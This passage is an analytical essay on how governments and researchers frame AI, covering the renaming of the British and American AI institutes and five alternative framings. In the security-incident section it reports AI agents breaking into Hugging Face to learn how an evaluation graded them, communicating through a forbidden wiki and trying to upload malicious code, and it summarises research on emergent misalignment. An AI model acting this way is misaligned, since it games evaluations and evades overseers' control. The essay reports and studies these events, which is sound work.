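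Some research on AI's effects on society also continued. The AI Security Institute's website features a study of political persuasion by chatbots, which was published in *Science* and involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Such inaccuracy is close to the misinformation that Sunak mentioned in 2023.

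The institute's security work also grew. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, which attracted interest from other governments (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). The institute also tracks how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best closed models at hacking. It found that two recent Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 the institute joined the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre in announcing new national defences against AI risks (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

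### Who checks for bias

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's work. He pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and doubted that anyone else would deal with these harms. Kyle answered that his department was dealing with them elsewhere, including through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. But the challenge opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 in total, while the institute spends tens of millions of pounds a year.

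The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is not the best example for Birtwistle's argument, because the institute focuses on leading companies' general-purpose models. Even before it was renamed, the institute would probably not have tested the algorithm behind that scandal or Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

Britain's plans for its own public services are a better reason to worry about excluding bias from the institute's work. The government announced the new name together with an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in those services. If Claude were used there, its biases could affect many people, and the institute was the public body with the access and expertise to look for them. The exclusion therefore mattered in practice, even if the institute had done little work on bias before.

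Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of AI companies. She welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the risks of using AI in defence, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could approve systems that were not ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill, as it did before the renaming.

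### The American centre's new tasks

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The institute's early aims were broader than security. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice about a group of outside partners, described the group as part of the agency's efforts to create "safe and trustworthy" AI. In 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke about reducing the risks of models and about using watermarks to distinguish AI-generated content from real content.

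Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the American institute's renaming on 3 June 2025. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The table compares the stated tasks.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing developers' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
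| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Main focus |
| Watermarking AI-generated content | Early priority | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not a main task | Capabilities, security flaws and "malign foreign influence" |
| Other countries' rules | Cooperation with allies | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

The last two rows show the clearest break, and both follow from treating AI as a strategic asset. In explaining the change, Lutnick promised that national-security standards would no longer limit innovators, then that CAISI would keep AI secure to those same standards. Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard, called this language "somewhat contradictory". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said in a statement that Chris MacKenzie published for the group that the change continued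 the institute's "core mission under a new name".

Much of the security work began under the old name. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce with defence, energy, homeland-security and health agencies to test AI models for national-security risks, including nuclear, chemical and conventional military ones. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents the taskforce as a way to maintain American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American innovation. The Biden administration was therefore already using the strategic-asset framing seven months before Lutnick changed the name. CAISI kept the taskforce and expanded it from the six agencies named in the original announcement to more than ten by May 2026, although the growth depends partly on whether an agency inside a larger department counts separately.

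The Trump administration also changed priorities before it changed names. In March 2025 NIST sent consortium members a revised agreement, in which it removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". NIST took "Safety" out of the consortium's name 14 months later, in May 2026, when it also widened the group's scope to AI innovation and adoption (NIST).

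### What the centre published

Before it was renamed CAISI, the US AI Safety Institute published tests of American models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had examined jointly with the British institute in late 2024. Since then, its most prominent reports have been about Chinese models, including evaluations of DeepSeek's models published in September 2025 and May 2026.

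In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. It also counted how often the models repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives. The American government had stopped asking its partners for expertise in fairness, but it was now measuring political bias in a rival's models. Fairness research also looks for slanted output, but its purpose is to protect people whom an American system might treat unfairly, rather than to protect the country from foreign influence.

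CAISI kept testing American models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on innovation without guardrails. CAISI's older agreements with developers remained in place, though officials had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations (ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

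In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on AI models. An executive order that month directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The Republican senator Ted Budd objected to the halt in a letter to the White House (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He agreed that the security agencies should be involved but wanted CAISI to keep publishing, partly because its reports had exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. People who see AI as a strategic asset can therefore disagree about secrecy, which keeps information from rivals but also prevents American companies from learning which products are unsafe.

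In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But that month the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after news of the halt. Officials may have been more willing to publicise assessments of a rival's models than of American ones, but one exception to the halt is not enough to establish that this was a policy.

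### Money and influence

Renaming the American institute CAISI did not bring it a larger regular budget. Congress provided up to $10 million in both fiscal 2024, before the change, and fiscal 2026, after it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that a government loan raised the 2026 total to about $15 million, and that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News counts only the $10 million and puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year.

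Transformer reports that CAISI continued to test models much as it had under Biden, but had little influence on decisions about them. It was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The safety documents for those models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by British testers and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but this is a poor public record for a body meant to be the industry's main contact in government.

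Some of this weakness comes from personal and political conflicts that did not result from replacing "safety" with "standards and innovation" in the centre's name. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and by November officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House.

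### A third American name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In early December Trump explained his preference by saying "it's not artificial, it's super", and added that it might sometimes be "too super". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term.

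This renaming is the best available test of the effect of a name alone, because the government changed the name without redesigning the centre. The list of tasks on the NIST page is almost word for word the list from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still promises to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

One project continued under all three of the institute's names. In February 2025, the AI Safety Institute agreed to develop tests with the company Scale AI, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. The resulting test, published in October 2026, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for either harmless or dangerous ends. Scale found that models usually answered a question even when they identified it as one that might be dangerous (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

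Congress may choose a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the body in law under that name, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A legal mandate and a larger budget would probably change the centre's work much more than adding "security" to its name.

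### British access to American models

The strategic-asset framing has also affected the British institute from outside. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American companies to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their reviews. That month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). British access resumed after 17 days. The institute's security-focused name did not prevent the interruption, even if Kyle had hoped it would protect the relationship with Washington.

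In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude that the institute can no longer take early access to unreleased models for granted. They recommend that it also help British companies that check AI systems for customers, and do more research on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. The institute could do this work without waiting for a company or the White House to give it an unreleased model.

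## Proposals for broader framings

The American government renamed its AI centre in September 2026, but the centre's list of tasks stayed almost the same. Some researchers and officials have proposed going further, with a new description of AI that would lead to new research and policies.

### New metaphors

The European Parliament's research service published an early case for broader framings, *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (Boucher, 2021). Philip Boucher objects to the word "intelligence" because it defines the technology by how well it seems to perform, so the word can refer to almost anything, from a thermostat to the Terminator. It also invites people to measure machines against humans at the same tasks, when the two might do better at complementary ones. He objects to "race" because it implies a single finish line, with Europe struggling for third place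 behind the United States and China.

Boucher recommends naming the technique and the setting, such as "biometric identification in public spaces". This is good advice, since people who disagree about "AI" may well agree about face recognition in railway stations. He also suggests speaking of an "AI Olympics" or of "moonshots", which would leave room for both competition and cooperation. These terms are less convincing because they still suggest rivalry between countries. Newspapers rank countries by medals during the Olympics, and the United States went to the Moon largely to get there before the Soviet Union.

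The race metaphor has survived such criticism. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins super intelligence "wins". In response, Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that panic about rogue machines and utopian hype both rest on broken metaphors. Five other proposals go beyond changing the vocabulary.

### AI as normal technology

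The best-known proposal is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the case against predictive optimisation. They describe current AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and recommend treating it as one. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent.

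The prediction rests on how long new technology takes to spread. Before a new ability affects the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. Criminals can skip most of these steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misuse, which depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

They set out the resulting policy in a May 2026 essay in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their proposals include funding AI-assisted security tests of hospitals, schools and power grids, rewarding people who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They are less confident in nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works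 partly because enriched uranium is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

A calculation helps compare the two policies. Suppose hospitals have 1,000 serious software flaws that a new model could exploit, and repair 50 a month. Repairing them all takes 20 months, during which an average of 500 flaws are open. If attackers get the model at once, that makes 10,000 flaw-months of exposure. The table shows what happens if the government triples the rate of repair, delays the attackers by six months, or does both.

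| Flaws repaired each month | Attackers get the model at once | Attackers get it six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 flaw-months | 4,900 flaw-months |
| 150 | 3,300 flaw-months | 30 flaw-months |

Faster repair does more than delay in this example, but combining them nearly eliminates the exposure. Kapoor and Narayanan accept short delays for this reason. They object to "extraordinary" interventions, in which a government acts on harms it only anticipates, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible.

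The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not of the risks. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect, so governments may have to stop companies from selling some models. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience helps wherever a danger comes from, and that advocates of restrictions should say where they would stop. Their reply is strong for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which have known defences, but weaker for dangers that nobody has identified, because governments cannot screen for them.

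Another weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, is that resilience requires many agencies to work together over years, something they think the American government is bad at. If they are right, choosing resilience instead of restrictions could leave the public without either.

The name also has risks. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, predicts that "AI as normal technology" will become a catchphrase that people misinterpret. The reviewer points out that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, but a lobbyist who opposes all rules could still use the word "normal" to argue against them.

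### What 2026 did to the thesis

AI advanced extremely fast in 2026, and solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns how fast AI changes the economy, so these advances do not refute it. In May, Thompson found that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

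Narayanan and Kapoor have been consistent about what counts as evidence. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them adopted the pair's view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this was the wrong reason. By the same logic, one brilliant model is no reason to abandon the view. But they also describe their view as "almost tautological", and a prediction compatible with both good and bad models is hard to test.

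At a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan added that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). This exception is no longer remote, because AI already does a growing share of the work of building its successors. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. His condition would be more useful if it included a threshold, such as how fast output per worker would have to grow before he gave up the thesis.

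The security incidents of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the view of AI as a normal technology. Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another, although this was forbidden, or attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and offer their own view as a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

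The incidents support the 2025 essay's recommendation better than its description of AI as a normal technology. Stronger isolation of the test systems and closer monitoring would have limited the damage, whatever caused the agents' behaviour. But no earlier general-purpose technology broke into a company to find out how it was being graded, and researchers who thought of AI as an optimiser had better reason to expect that. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but is not an argument against it.

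### Large models as cultural and social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, March 2025) proposes a different framing, comparing large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use what others know. A market price, for instance, condenses many facts about production, so someone can buy bread without knowing anything about the harvest. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

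Any such summary loses information. Before 2008, central banks watched a few economic variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis began. Large models are most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

The details a summary omits can also determine who gains from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe how traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators bought from farmers and mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that seemed purely technical. Welfare applicants scored by a model could be in a similar position.

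People who accept this account would fund joint work by social scientists and computer scientists, partly to find out whether models make culture more uniform. Suppose 70% of applicants write formal cover letters and a chatbot always writes in the most common style. If half of all applicants use it, 85% of letters will be formal. Farrell and colleagues suggest countering this by designing models that represent different perspectives and debate one another. Other researchers have begun to use the framing, and *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) proposes ways to evaluate generative AI as a cultural technology.

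On policy, Farrell and colleagues point to institutions that developed around earlier technologies, such as editors and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for banks. They also describe a lasting conflict between people who produce information and companies that distribute it, since each side profits when the other charges less. That conflict gives governments a reason to regulate how AI companies pay for the work they train on.

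The most serious objection concerns agents. Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that more data and computing power would not change this. By the end of 2026, companies were selling agents to the public. Farrell and Shalizi still consider it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) also argues that language models are not agents, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they do not respond to reasons. It accepts that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires can help predict its behaviour.

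For a security team, assuming that an agent wants the answers to a test is useful if it helps an engineer guess the agent's next move, even if the agent wants nothing. The claim about data and computing power may still hold, since developers also trained models to complete long tasks and connected them to other software. But the Hugging Face break-in makes it much harder to defend Farrell and colleagues' claim that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from the real problems. Their comparison with markets and print does not depend on that claim.

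### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their society even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. The paper observes that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on human labour, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

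If AI does most of this work, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers. If it angers a tenth of them so much that they stop working, it loses 8% of its revenue. If most of its revenue comes from AI companies' profits and only 20% from workers, it loses 2% from the same protest. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

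One institution may not be able to protect people from another. A government could tax AI profits and share the money among citizens, but they would then depend on the government for income while it no longer depended on their taxes. Companies that grow rich from AI could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. In the longer term they want research on "ecosystem alignment", which concerns whole societies of people and machines. Their proposed policies include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and progressive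 taxes on AI revenue. They admit that such restrictions would mostly gain time and that a country adopting them alone might fall behind.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account treats people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but few in which people notice and fight back. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, protects workers more strongly than the United States and may absorb the shock better.

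Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. They expect competition to push aside those who resist, and AI-assisted police to make protest less effective. The screenwriters' strike supports both sides. It worked because studios could not make programmes without writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth or the same everywhere. Whether resistance succeeds probably depends on whether people organise while employers and governments still need them.

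### AI as a public good

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Street lighting is the usual example. Published research on how to test AI also fits the definition. Computing time does not, because two laboratories cannot use the same chip at the same moment. Politicians such as Xi Jinping use the phrase more loosely, to describe AI that benefits everyone.

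The economic argument is that companies provide too little of such things. Suppose a new test for dangerous behaviour would cost $10 million to develop and save each of 20 AI companies $1 million. The total benefit would be twice the cost, but no company would have a reason to pay for it alone. A government could fund it, or several governments could share the cost, perhaps through a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

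Some public projects already exist. Since January 2024 the National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme, has given researchers computing time and data from government agencies and companies. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland released Apertus, a language model with documented training data.

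The main difficulty for a public AI laboratory is scale. In 2025 xAI had about 200,000 advanced chips in a single data centre, and few governments would pay for anything comparable. Supporters can reply that a public laboratory doesn't need to build the largest model. University researchers need enough computing power to study models independently, and a translation model for a small language may be worth having even if no company would profit from it.

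Public computing also appeals to people who see AI as a strategic asset. The Trump administration's plan for winning the AI race, for example, supports the National AI Research Resource. A policy can therefore attract money under either framing, but the framing may affect whether foreign researchers can use the computers and whether anyone publishes the results.

### AI as a character

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models, which describes the character it wants them to have. An earlier version listed separate principles, whereas the new one mostly explains the reasons for behaving in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for a few very dangerous subjects. Claude uses the document to produce training material, such as example conversations and rankings of possible answers. The approach has something in common with the simulator account,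 since developers train the model to keep to one character.

The best evidence for thinking this way comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The model apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it.

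People who adopt this framing would study which training texts change a model's general behaviour and whether its character is stable under pressure. They might ask governments to make companies publish their models' constitutions and let outsiders check whether the models follow them.

It is hard to tell whether a model has good character or only behaves as if it does. The o3 study suggested that a model may keep its promises mainly because it expects a reward for honesty. To guard against this kind of failure, Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight above its other values, including its other ethical judgements, when they conflict, because training may have given it flawed values without anyone noticing. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on the same training, so outsiders still have to test how models behave when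 they believe nobody is grading them.

Who writes the character also matters. Farrell and Shalizi note that Chinese models avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and expect that constitutional methods could make such training more effective. Anthropic tried a more democratic approach in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for an experimental model. But a company that invites public contributions can still decide which ones to use.

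### How to spend $100 million

The table shows, in millions of dollars, how a supporter of each framing might divide $100 million of government funding for AI research. The figures are illustrative, since none of the proposals includes a budget.

| Framing | Security and resilience | AI's effects on culture and work | Measuring and protecting human influence | Public computing and open research | How training shapes models |
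|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | 60 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Cultural and social technology | 5 | 55 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 10 | 20 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| Public good | 10 | 10 | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| Character | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 65 |

A minister who wanted to please everyone could average the five budgets, which would give each kind of research between $16 million and $24 million. This would suit social scientists, who can do a lot with $20 million, but not a computing centre. If each advanced chip costs $40,000, including its share of the building and equipment, $60 million buys 1,500 chips and $21 million buys only about 525.

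The five groups would also disagree about individual projects. Suppose a university wants to train a powerful model and publish it for anyone to download. Supporters of AI as a public good would approve. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept it, because similar models will soon be available anyway, but would want hospitals to have time to prepare. Researchers who study character would worry that anyone could retrain the model to remove the character its developers gave it. Farrell and colleagues would ask whose writing the model was trained on and who would profit, while Kulveit and colleagues would ask which human jobs and decisions it would replace.

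A government can fund the cheapest useful work that a theory recommends without accepting the whole theory. Security work is a strong candidate for the first large investment because it protects people against ordinary criminals as well as AI. An annual survey of how many important decisions companies and agencies leave to AI might cost only a few million dollars. The survey would be useful even if Kulveit and colleagues are wrong about where society is heading, because it would also help settle how fast AI is spreading.

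Conditions attached to funding also matter. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 407 AI-related funding opportunities from the American government, only nine of which contained explicit AI guardrails.

### Giving officials a clear task

A broad framing can be correct and still give officials no guidance on what to do. A customs officer can check whether a chip exceeds an export limit, and a manufacturer can follow a standard for a medical device. It is much less obvious how either should act on the idea that AI is a cultural technology or that society is gradually losing influence.

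*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics of its present harms. It concludes that each narrative narrows the policies that seem possible, and recommends more pragmatic regulation. The paper examines only one text from each group, which is enough to show what some advocates want but not how governments responded. Its recommendation also leaves officials to work out the details of pragmatic regulation.

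Gaikwad and colleagues offer a more practical test. For any rule, they ask who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct a mistake. They applied this test to North Carolina, using interviews with nine members of its AI council and 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing this instruction states that it creates no enforceable right. A person who never receives a notice therefore cannot use the document to demand one.

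Some of the five proposals are easier to turn into instructions than others. Resilience is easy, because a health ministry can order security tests of every hospital by a certain date. A government could also require AI companies to publish their constitutions. A statistics office could measure AI's share of the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still have to work out the thresholds at which people lose critical influence, so nobody yet knows what the government should do if the share rises from 10% to 20%. The cultural account is harder to turn into instructions, though one could start by asking who pays writers.

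A clearly defined task can still be the wrong one. Amsterdam's developers equalised wrongful flags across groups, but this did not address the Participation Council's objection to scoring applicants at all.
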